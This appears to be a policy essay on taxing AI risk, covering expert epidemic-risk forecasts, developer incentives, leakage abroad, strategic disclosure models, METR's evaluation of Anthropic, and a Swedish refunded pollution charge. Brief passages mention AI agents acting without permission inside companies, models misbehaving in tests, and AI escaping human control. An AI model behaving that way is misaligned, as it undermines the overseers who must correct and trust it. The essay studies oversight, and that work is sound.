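Most tax bills would be for a particular model, and experts can usefully estimate the danger a particular ability adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If each life is valued at $10 million, such an epidemic would cost at least $1 trillion, so the extra 1.2 percentage points would justify a tax of $12 billion a year.

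The experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the annual risk would be 1.25%, or 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. These safeguards would cut the tax on the risk above the usual 0.3% from $9.5 billion to $1 billion. Part of that reduction would come from screening by DNA sellers, so an AI developer couldn't achieve all of it alone.

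Forecasts like these can go out of date quickly. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. But better evidence helps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk became much narrower after they saw each other's predictions and the results of a randomised trial of language models' effect on laboratory skills.

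Smaller disasters will probably provide more evidence. In mid-2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some harms are already totaled each year, such as cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which the same experts expected to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

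The critics are therefore right that nobody can defend a particular tax rate for the risk of extinction. But for misuse and accidents that people can study, officials could set a rate that was off by several times and still much closer to the truth than a rate of zero.

### Optimistic developers

Even if a regulator could put a sensible price on the harm, the company might disagree with that price. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this disagreement can make Pigouvian taxes fail.

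The model has one developer, a population of identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each licence does a little harm to every person, but the developer considers only the harm to itself. The developer also expects less harm than the rest of society does.

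For example, suppose a buyer values a licence at $1,000 and pays that much for it. The regulator expects each licence to do $2,000 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $500. If the government charges for harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $500 a licence and goes ahead. If the government charges its estimate of $2,000 in advance, the developer withdraws the system, however little harm it expects.

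Under the advance charge, an optimistic developer tests on too many people because it expects good results and so overvalues the test. For example, suppose a test on a quarter of the people needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of providing one. If the developer expects twice as much benefit from a later release as the regulator does, the model's formula gives a test up to four times too big.

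The regulator could adjust the tax to correct for the developer's optimism, but only if it knew what the developer believed. The developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because that would lower its adjusted tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it, and sets the maximum number of test users. After seeing the results, the regulator permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this rule gives the best possible outcome, even when companies can't pay for all the damage they do. Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it.

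This is a strong argument against relying on liability, which charges after the harm, but a weaker one against a risk tax, which charges before. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that a tax with sudden jumps could match their rule, for example by confiscating the revenue of a developer that tested on too many people. They show only that a tax at a constant rate per licence can't match it.

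The model also leaves out the main advantage of a tax, which is that it encourages better safeguards. The developer in the model chooses how many people use the system but can't spend money to make it safer.

The most important assumption is that the developer can undo a release. That is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. But a developer can't recall a model whose parameters it has published, and a sufficiently dangerous system could do its damage during the test.

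Guerreiro and colleagues relate their result to economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 finding that mistakes in a tax rate sometimes matter much more than mistakes in a limit. Suppose five developers would each gain $10 billion from a dangerous training run. A tax of $11 billion per run would stop all five, but a tax of $9 billion would stop none. If officials can't estimate the harm to within 10%, and five such runs would be much worse than one, they should limit the number of runs directly.

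### The first company to reach a capability

AI risk may not add up as pollution does, because the first company to reach a capability may add more danger than those that follow. The commenter who raised this point against Sammet and Wale's proposal also questioned whether a tax was the right tool, thinking that probably fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race to human-level AI. Taxes work well when billions of people each do a little harm and nobody can supervise them all. With so few developers, the commenter thought it more practical to require them to get an international body's permission to train the most powerful models.

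A flat rate would charge followers too much. But a risk tax is supposed to depend on how much each company changes the probability of harm, so it could charge the first company $1 billion and the next $50 million.

The harder problem is that the change depends on what other companies do. Suppose two companies are a week apart in reaching a capability that adds $1 billion of expected harm. If either stopped, the other would create the danger anyway. Each company's own decision therefore adds almost nothing to the expected harm, so under the formula almost all of the $1 billion goes untaxed.

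Officials could charge each of the two companies for the full $1 billion of harm, as if it were the only one responsible, but the charges would then total $2 billion. If each company expected to earn $700 million, both would abandon the capability, even though their combined gain of $1.4 billion would exceed the harm. An official who decides whether to permit the capability at all doesn't have to divide the blame between the companies.

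However, the commenter's claim about followers isn't always true. Suppose the leading company keeps its model behind filters that block requests for help with weapons, and a year later a follower publishes the parameters of an equally capable model. The follower may add more danger than the leader did. A tax on only the leader wouldn't cover this added danger, so officials would have to assess each release separately.

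Sammet and Wale admit that a new tax couldn't cover models that companies had already trained, which would give those companies a strong advantage over newcomers. This would make the tax more attractive to the companies already in front.

This is the most fundamental objection to the theory, because better data wouldn't resolve it. It matters most when several developers are close together, a situation that a permit system handles better than a tax.

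### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Officials can measure computing power more easily than danger, so many proposals tax computing power. This taxes some models too much for the danger they pose and others too little. A small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

The tax could also discourage useful work. Faivre and Cen point out that most companies further along the supply chain adapt someone else's model, and that a tax on any training would push them to use the model unchanged. A hospital might then skip the extra training that would stop a model from giving bad medical advice.

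Companies can easily avoid a tax that applies only above a threshold. Suppose a company would owe $100 million for any training run above a certain size, and it plans a run 5% over the limit. Training 5% less would save it $100 million and make the public hardly any safer. Companies might also reorganise to avoid a tax. Faivre and Cen expect that a tax on "AI firms" could lead some to split into several specialised businesses, and that a tax on "AI activities" could lead them to classify as much of their work as possible as something else.

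Another commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested that a developer could train a large model as several smaller ones and combine them afterwards. Sammet and Wale doubted this would work for very capable systems, which probably need to be large during training to learn complex tasks.

Safety rules depend on the same kind of proxy, such as training cost in California's SB 1047 and revenue in SB 53. But a company would spend much more to stay under a tax threshold, because just crossing it could mean owing a very large sum, while crossing the threshold in SB 53 means having to publish some documents.

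The objection is sound and is a good reason to reject a tax based on computing power alone. A tax based on each model's danger would avoid the problem, but only if officials could assess that danger.

### Moving the danger abroad

ITIF, a think tank that several large AI companies support, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a US tax on computing power wouldn't slow AI down worldwide and would only send investment elsewhere. It says developers have already begun looking abroad for data centre sites as US politicians resist new ones, and names Brazil and Mexico as the newest destinations.

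Economists call this leakage, and it is worse for catastrophic AI risk than for most pollution. When a polluting factory moves abroad, its former neighbours at least breathe cleaner air, but a dangerous AI project that moves abroad still endangers people in the country it left, and their government can no longer inspect it.

Even partial leakage can defeat the tax. Suppose the tax stops ten projects, each with $1 billion of expected harm to the world. If three restart in countries with weaker rules and become twice as dangerous, total expected harm falls from $10 billion to $6 billion. If six do, it rises to $12 billion.

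One reply is to tax AI where people use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax at the point of sale, which would apply wherever the company keeps its computers. Their tax is meant to address economic harms such as lost wages, but a risk tax could charge foreign developers for access to a country's customers in the same way. It would miss a developer that sold nothing there, such as a foreign military laboratory or a company that gave its model away.

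Competition with China makes the objection more serious. A US tax could help a less careful Chinese developer overtake the American leaders, which might leave the world in more danger than before. This is less likely if Chinese developers progress mainly by copying American models, because slowing the American leaders would then slow them too. If they make most of their advances independently, the tax would help them catch up.

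The argument about China applies to any expensive regulation. A safety rule that costs a developer $2 billion slows it down about as much as a $2 billion tax, so a company that warns about China only when it opposes a tax is applying the argument selectively. However, a tax usually costs a developer more than a rule that leads to the same safeguards.

ITIF shows that companies will consider building data centres abroad, but not that they would move their researchers and headquarters to avoid a risk tax, which would be much harder. Leakage is therefore a strong objection to a tax imposed by a small country acting alone. It is a weaker objection to a tax in the United States, where most frontier developers have their staff and many of their customers, and weaker still if several large countries act together.

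### Lost innovation

ITIF also argues that a compute tax would slow economic growth. It notes that US productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, and that official forecasts put growth at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. After ten years, an hour of work would produce about 17% more with 3% growth than with 1.4%. Delaying AI would be expensive if it can deliver even part of that gain.

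Muresianu, writing for the Tax Foundation, makes a similar case. He cites Federal Reserve research that attributes part of the income gap between Europe and the United States since 2000 to Europe's lower investment in new technology. He also blames some of Japan's stagnation on its slow adoption of software, and he asks readers to imagine a 19th-century tax meant to slow down the railways.

Both authors were mostly answering people who want to tax AI to raise revenue or protect jobs, so only some of their arguments apply to a risk tax:

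| Argument | Made by | Does it apply to a risk tax? |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity, and a tax would slow its adoption | ITIF, Muresianu | Yes, if the tax is higher than the harm or AI's benefits spread widely |
| Investment would move abroad | ITIF | Yes |
| AI isn't shrinking the tax base | ITIF, Muresianu | No, because the tax isn't meant to replace lost revenue |
| AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment | ITIF | No, because the tax isn't meant to protect jobs |
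| The tax system doesn't favour machines over workers | Muresianu | No |
| Corporate income tax already covers AI profits | Muresianu | No, because it doesn't charge for danger |

ITIF, for instance, calculates that workers' share of national income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. This may well be correct, but someone could accept it and still want to charge a developer for increasing the risk of an epidemic.

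The argument about growth is harder to answer. In theory, a tax equal to the harm stops only the projects that do more harm than good. This holds if developers receive most of the benefit from what they make, as they do in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, where the developer charges each customer the full value of the product.

Real innovators receive much less. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $3 billion, give everyone else $20 billion of benefits and cause $5 billion of expected harm. A $5 billion tax would stop the release, and society would lose a net $18 billion.

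Economists would normally solve this with a separate subsidy for the benefits, such as public money for medical research that uses AI. Governments already subsidise the industry through tax breaks, though these are less targeted. Neither ITIF nor Muresianu compares the growth a tax would prevent with the harm it would prevent, and a policymaker would need estimates of both.

Even enormous benefits don't automatically justify a small chance of extinction. The reader who calculated the $99 billion bill worried that unaffordable insurance might ban something with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. *The Economics of p(doom)* models nearly the same gamble. It finds that if the danger comes all at once when AI takes over, society should accept the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The reader's 0.38% is above that threshold, though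 the threshold depends on the model's assumptions.

### Paying for permission

A company that has paid for the risk it creates may feel entitled to create it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about making the staff wait now seemed to think they were buying a service.

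The fine was only about $3. A fine of $300 would presumably have made the parents arrive on time. For AI, the danger is a tax high enough to make executives feel they have done their duty but too low to change what they do. This could easily happen, since companies would lobby for a low rate.

A risk tax is more like actual permission to create risk if companies get something in return for paying it, such as the protection from lawsuits in the original Baker-Shultz carbon tax plan. AI developers could ask for the same protection, and if they got it, a tax set too low would leave victims worse off than no tax would.

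Safety rules also allow a developer to release a model that is still somewhat dangerous, as long as it has passed every required test. The objection that a tax permits risk is therefore a reason to prefer a ban to a tax, but not to prefer a testing rule.

Faivre and Cen think some harms shouldn't have a price. If a company could pay for each violation of somebody's privacy, the law would be treating some violations as acceptable. One could say the same about risking people's lives without their consent. But societies routinely accept very small risks of this kind, for example by letting aircraft fly over houses, so the size of the risk has to matter.

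A tax is also less suitable when the harm can't be repaired. Officials who set a sulphur tax too low can measure the pollution and raise the rate the next year, but if they set a tax on extinction risk too low, they may never get to correct it, and the revenue can't compensate anyone after an extinction. A government that believes a system has a significant chance of causing irreversible catastrophe should forbid that system, and tax the smaller risks of the systems it allows.

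## How should policymakers weigh what companies tell them?

An AI developer usually knows more than any regulator about what its models can do, how they have misbehaved in tests and what better safeguards would cost. It also gains or loses money depending on how it describes these things. Under a risk tax equal to the expected harm, a developer that persuaded officials to halve a $2 billion estimate would save $1 billion. Under a safety rule, it could exaggerate the cost of a safeguard to persuade officials not to require it.

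Companies supply some of the best information available, and officials would lose it if they disbelieved everything companies told them. But believing every claim would lead officials to set the tax too low. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from an adviser who has a stake in the listener's decision.

### Advice from an interested expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something a decision maker needs to know, but whose interests differ from the decision maker's. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decision maker can't check it. In this model, the expert reveals at most which of several ranges the truth lies in.

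Suppose the risk from an AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the risk. The company wants the rules to be 0.1 less strict, so if the risk is 0.6, it wants a strictness of 0.5. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. Each knows what the other wants, but only the company knows the risk.

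Asking companies to report their exact risk won't work. If the regulator took the reports at face value, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. A regulator that expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would report 0.4 instead. Each correction would lead the company to understate its risk further, until the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer statement can be honest. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is above or below a cut-off, x. The regulator then picks the middle of the range, which is x ÷ 2 after a low report and (1 + x) ÷ 2 after a high one. A company exactly at the cut-off must like these two responses equally, or it would shade its report. What it wants, x − 0.1, therefore has to be halfway between them:

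x − 0.1 = ½ × [x ÷ 2 + (1 + x) ÷ 2]

x = 0.7

The regulator chooses a strictness of 0.35 after a low report and 0.85 after a high one. A company with a risk of 0.75 wants a strictness of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits that the risk is high. The company can't credibly be more precise than "low" or "high", because each report covers a range of risk levels, each range has to be 0.4 shorter than the one below it, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1.

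The cut-off is 0.5 plus twice the gap between what the company and the regulator want. When the gap reaches 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1, so the "low" range covers every possible level of risk and nothing the company says is credible. With a gap of only 0.02, the company could credibly distinguish five levels of risk.

A risk tax creates a wider gap between a company's interests and the regulator's than a safety rule does. A company facing a safety rule still wants some precautions, because an accident would hurt it too. But once officials start calculating its tax, the company wants the lowest possible estimate of harm, whether its AI models are safe or dangerous, so in the model a regulator would learn nothing from its unsupported claims.

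In the model, the regulator knows exactly how biased the company is, but real officials have to guess. The company also speaks only once, whereas a real company has a reason to be more honest if it wants officials to believe it next year too. Most importantly, nobody in the model can check the company's claims or punish it for false ones, but policymakers can make both possible.

### Testing a company's claims

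A company's admission that its models are dangerous deserves more weight than its reassurance that they're safe, because the admission goes against its financial interest. In the example, a report of high risk narrows the possible risk to a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.7 for a report of low risk. Dario Amodei's suggestion of a 3% tax on AI sales deserves extra weight for the same reason.

A statement that seems to hurt a company with one audience may help it with another. A developer that warns legislators about the power of its next model is also advertising the model to investors and customers. An admission that its safeguards failed in a third of tests has no such advantage, so officials should find it more convincing.

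Some claims become credible only when the speaker backs them by giving something up. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they're good, so the answer is useless. An AI company's claim to be careful has the same problem.

A useful commitment costs a company little if it is telling the truth and a lot if it isn't. Suppose a developer says that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident. Officials could ask it to accept full liability for such an accident, whoever was at fault, and to prove that it could pay. The expected cost of that promise is $1 million if the claim is true, but $100 million if the real chance is 1 in 100, in which case the company should hesitate. A promise that the company can drop when it becomes expensive, like Anthropic's former commitment to pause development, doesn't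 meet this standard.

Data that regulators can check can be better still. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with research on verifiable information, which speakers can withhold but can't lie about. Regulators can then learn a lot from silence. Suppose developers can publish proof of their risk on the same 0 to 1 scale, and the regulator assumes that any developer that stays silent has the average risk of 0.5. Every developer with a lower risk will publish. The silent ones now average 0.75, so those below 0.75 publish too, and this continues until only the most dangerous have anything to gain from silence.

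Regulators can infer that a company's undisclosed test result is bad only if they know the company ran the test. Otherwise, a company that expects a bad result could avoid testing and truthfully say it has no evidence of danger. Officials can prevent this by naming the tests in advance and treating a missing result as a bad one. The inference also fails if a company has an innocent reason for secrecy, such as keeping instructions for a weapon out of the wrong hands.

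Officials can also compare what a company tells investors with what it tells legislators. A company has reason to tell investors that its product is powerful and that regulation won't hurt sales, and to tell legislators that the product is harmless and that regulation would ruin the company. For example, a developer that tells a committee it can't afford $20 million for required testing may have told shareholders that it plans to spend $10 billion on computing power.

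US securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts, which makes a share prospectus a useful source. Its figures and changes in wording between versions are more informative than its list of risks, where lawyers include almost every conceivable danger to protect the company from lawsuits. When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, for example, legislators could reasonably have asked what had changed since its last risk report.

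Policymakers should ask a company's rivals and critics the same questions they ask the company. If a developer says that monitoring its models would cost $500 million a year and a competitor says $50 million, policymakers can ask both for an itemised budget. The competitor may be understating the cost, perhaps because it already has the monitoring and wants its rivals to have to pay for it too. But the two companies have opposite reasons to mislead, so each will look for mistakes in the other's figures.

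Agreement among companies is weaker evidence when they all want the same thing. Every frontier developer would save money if officials underestimated AI risk, so five developers who call a tax rate too high don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. Critics have interests as well. An auditing firm would profit from compulsory audits, and a campaign group may raise more money when the public is frightened.

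### What commenters send to regulators

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. Companies might use this process to flood officials with so much technical material that nobody else can keep up, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. They chose dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance, and collected 13,698 comments. After they removed comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and additional attachments, 2,664 remained.

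They used a language model to find every source that the comments cited, and tested its accuracy against about 100 comments that they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research, legal material, government documents and websites, and compared different kinds of commenter while allowing for the length of each comment:

| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |
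| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times |

The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses but about three times as many legal sources. Businesses may be leaving the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

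Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and other groups cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so more often. The 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of self-citations included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited themselves, 64% of the works were preprints, papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed.

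Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than other people's, so Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with such evidence. They add that companies have much better access to officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also note that citing so little evidence is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

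The study can't show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets haven't led to a rule. It also counts citations without examining how commenters used them, and a comment with 30 weak sources isn't better than one with three good sources.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of AI companies' power as advisers, which comes mainly from knowledge that nobody else has, such as how often a model misbehaved in an internal test. A company can state such a figure without citing anything, or put it in an attachment that the study left out. The averages are also little guide to the behavior of frontier developers. Even if six of them had each commented on all 40 dockets, they would have written only about a third of the 709 business comments.

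Earlier research is mixed on whether comments influence rules. According to Tran and colleagues, several studies found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have more influence than others. But a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments they reject, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

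In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. AI companies are well placed to supply both, so agencies should ask them for the data behind their claims.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can examine a company's internal records and tell the public what it finds. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, did this at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company whose models help to build better ones could quickly create dangers that its regulators had not planned for.

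According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

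The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors speed up their work.

Safety can be a good reason for secrecy, since someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly wouldn't want Anthropic to publish advice on going faster. But the same information is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have released if it had cared only about safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for secrecy, saying that some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

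Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment “much more than would be ideal”.

METR's access was still valuable. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to twofold.

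METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. That would have been much harder to judge from the public report alone.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

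METR's complaint about the later assessment is more credible because METR doesn't object to every redaction. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier report and found the redactions justified on balance.

However, METR isn't independent in the way a government inspector would be. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can have other reasons to be lenient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff and its acknowledgement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

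Gyges's best point is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its private information, and it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions. METR says it made some of these choices because it needs good relations with the companies.

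Letting companies withdraw silently from an assessment could mislead the public. Suppose ten companies agree to one and the three with the worst results withdraw. The public would see seven reassuring results and might conclude that the whole industry was safe. All four companies stayed in METR's pilot, but a regulator relying on such reports should insist that evaluators name every company that starts.

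Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI risk is hard to audit. An accountant can check a company's books against established standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public because researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on someone else's private judgment.

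Companies would find it hard to publish all their evidence while keeping dangerous or valuable methods secret. A government agency could instead read the unredacted evidence and decide, in place of the company, which redactions to allow. The agency could also publish a description of everything it withheld. METR already does a version of this, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

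### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

Disclosure of funding is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules so that voters can see who pays for election campaigns. Agencies could similarly ask commenters who funded the research they cite. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator can interpret the company's advice only because it knows the direction of the company's bias.

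But people don't always make good use of knowing that an adviser has a financial interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high gave inflated advice. When they had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their advice further, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough to compensate. Disclosure therefore works best when officials can also compare a company's claims with another source.

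Limits on moving between government and industry address a different problem. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may avoid annoying it, and a former official may get meetings that a stranger wouldn't. US law already bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years, but it still lets them advise a company behind the scenes.

A broad ban on moving from government to industry could leave the government without experts. Suppose a researcher who could earn $1 million a year in industry takes a government job paying $200,000. She gives up $800,000 a year while she works there. If the ban then made her spend two years in another job at $200,000 before returning to industry, she would lose another $1.6 million. Many people would refuse the government job on those terms. A narrower rule could let her return to research immediately but bar her from lobbying her old agency or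 working on any case she had handled.

Whistleblower protection helps officials learn what a company would rather not tell them. Employees may know that a report leaves out a dangerous result, and a company is less likely to leave it out if any employee could safely reveal it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger, even if the company hasn't broken a law. Protection that covered only illegal conduct would exclude many warnings, because much of what worries people about AI is legal.

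The law also needs to protect whistleblowers from losing their shares, not just their jobs. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the reports. For an employee with $5 million in shares, a threat like that could matter much more than dismissal. Whistleblowers also need to be able to report to officials with technical expertise, since an official who doesn't understand a test result can't tell a real danger from a misunderstanding.

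That is one argument for publicly funded expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs its own researchers to test leading models. Part of a risk tax could pay for such an institute. Employing 200 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $12 billion annual tax that experts' estimates of epidemic risk could justify.

Public experts would still need access to models and records. If companies grant that access voluntarily, a government institute has some of METR's problems, because a company can threaten to stop cooperating. A legal power to demand documents would make the institute more independent than a larger budget would. Governments also have interests, such as wanting a national company to beat foreign rivals, so universities and non-profits should be able to challenge the official view.

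### The cost of excluding companies

A legislature that refuses to listen to companies in order to avoid their influence may make larger errors. In the model with a gap of 0.1, ignoring the company makes the regulator's average squared error 2.7 times as large, even though the company's advice is biased and vague.

Advice from self-interested companies can improve laws. Andreessen Horowitz had an obvious financial interest in defeating California's SB 1047, but it was right about a flaw in how the bill treated fine-tuned models, and legislators later changed that part. If they had ignored the firm because of its motives, they might have kept the mistake.

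Dickinson thinks officials' lack of knowledge is a reason for governments to make fewer laws about new technologies. He argues that officials can't gather all the scattered, fast-changing information a detailed rule requires, and that turning to the industry's experts for it invites regulatory capture. He would rather let courts apply general laws against fraud and negligence as cases arise.

Courts also get much of their expert knowledge from the companies they are judging. To deal with this, they make each side hand over documents and let the other side question its witnesses. A regulator can use both methods without waiting for harm to occur.

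Companies may also stop looking for problems if reporting them always costs money. US aviation regulators deal with this by waiving penalties for many accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential safety programme. An AI regulator could similarly waive fines for a developer that quickly reported a near miss. Waiving the tax would be harder to justify, because a near miss may show that the expected harm is higher than previously thought. The regulator could still charge the developer less than one that had hidden the same problem.

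## How could a risk tax survive company opposition?

A government could make a risk tax easier for AI companies to accept by refunding some of the money, raising the rate gradually, or letting insurers and investors set the price. It could also promise the revenue to people who would defend the tax. Most of these options reduce revenue or weaken the companies' incentive to be careful. Sweden has used refunds, the best-known option, with a tax on air pollution. They worked well there but would work less well in an industry with only a few developers.

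### Refunding the money

Companies dislike a risk tax mainly because it charges them for the harm that remains after they have taken precautions. Returning the money to them as a group could reduce their opposition. In 1992 Sweden began charging large combustion plants for nitrogen oxide pollution and returning almost all of the money to them. A plant pays for each kilogram it emits and gets a refund for each unit of useful energy it produces, so money moves from dirtier plants to cleaner ones.

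In 2024 the charge was 50 kronor a kilogram and the refund was about 8.61 kronor a megawatt-hour, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), an annual report from Sweden's environmental protection agency, Naturvårdsverket. A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours and emitted 10,000 kilograms would have paid 500,000 kronor and received 861,000, a gain of 361,000. If it had emitted 30,000 kilograms, it would have lost 639,000. The plants paid 573 million kronor in total, and the agency spent 11 million running the scheme. Of the 415 production units, 113 gained money and 302 lost it.

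Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009) report in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* that NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by half between 1992 and 2007. Total emissions hardly changed, because the scheme expanded to smaller plants and the energy it covered grew by 77%. By 2024 emissions per unit were about 57% below their starting level, but Naturvårdsverket says progress has stalled since the 2010s.

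The charge probably caused much of the early improvement. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, found that plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 were about as dirty when they entered as the original plants had been in 1992, and immediately began to improve. Most plants also emitted well below their legal limits, which the limits alone gave them no reason to do.

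France introduced a charge on the same pollutants in 1990 and spent the revenue on subsidies for cleaner equipment. It set the rate at about 1% of Sweden's because it was worried about competitiveness, and researchers found no effect on emissions. France also didn't require continuous monitoring, so the low rate may not be the only reason its results differed from Sweden's. Refunds helped Sweden charge far more without strong resistance. Sterner and Höglund report that only pulp and paper companies, which lost the most, were somewhat discontented.

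Now suppose that two AI developers of equal size cause 3 units and 1 unit of expected harm, and the government charges $100 million a unit:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Charge | $300 million | $100 million |
| Refund | $200 million | $200 million |
| Result | Pays $100 million | Gains $100 million |

The industry as a whole pays nothing, and the safer developer has a reason to defend the scheme. But if A causes one more unit of harm, it pays another $100 million and gets half of that back in its refund, so the extra harm costs it only $50 million. With ten equal developers, it would get back a tenth and the extra harm would cost it $90 million. Sterner and Höglund give the general formula:

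cost of one more unit = charge × (1 − the company's share of output)

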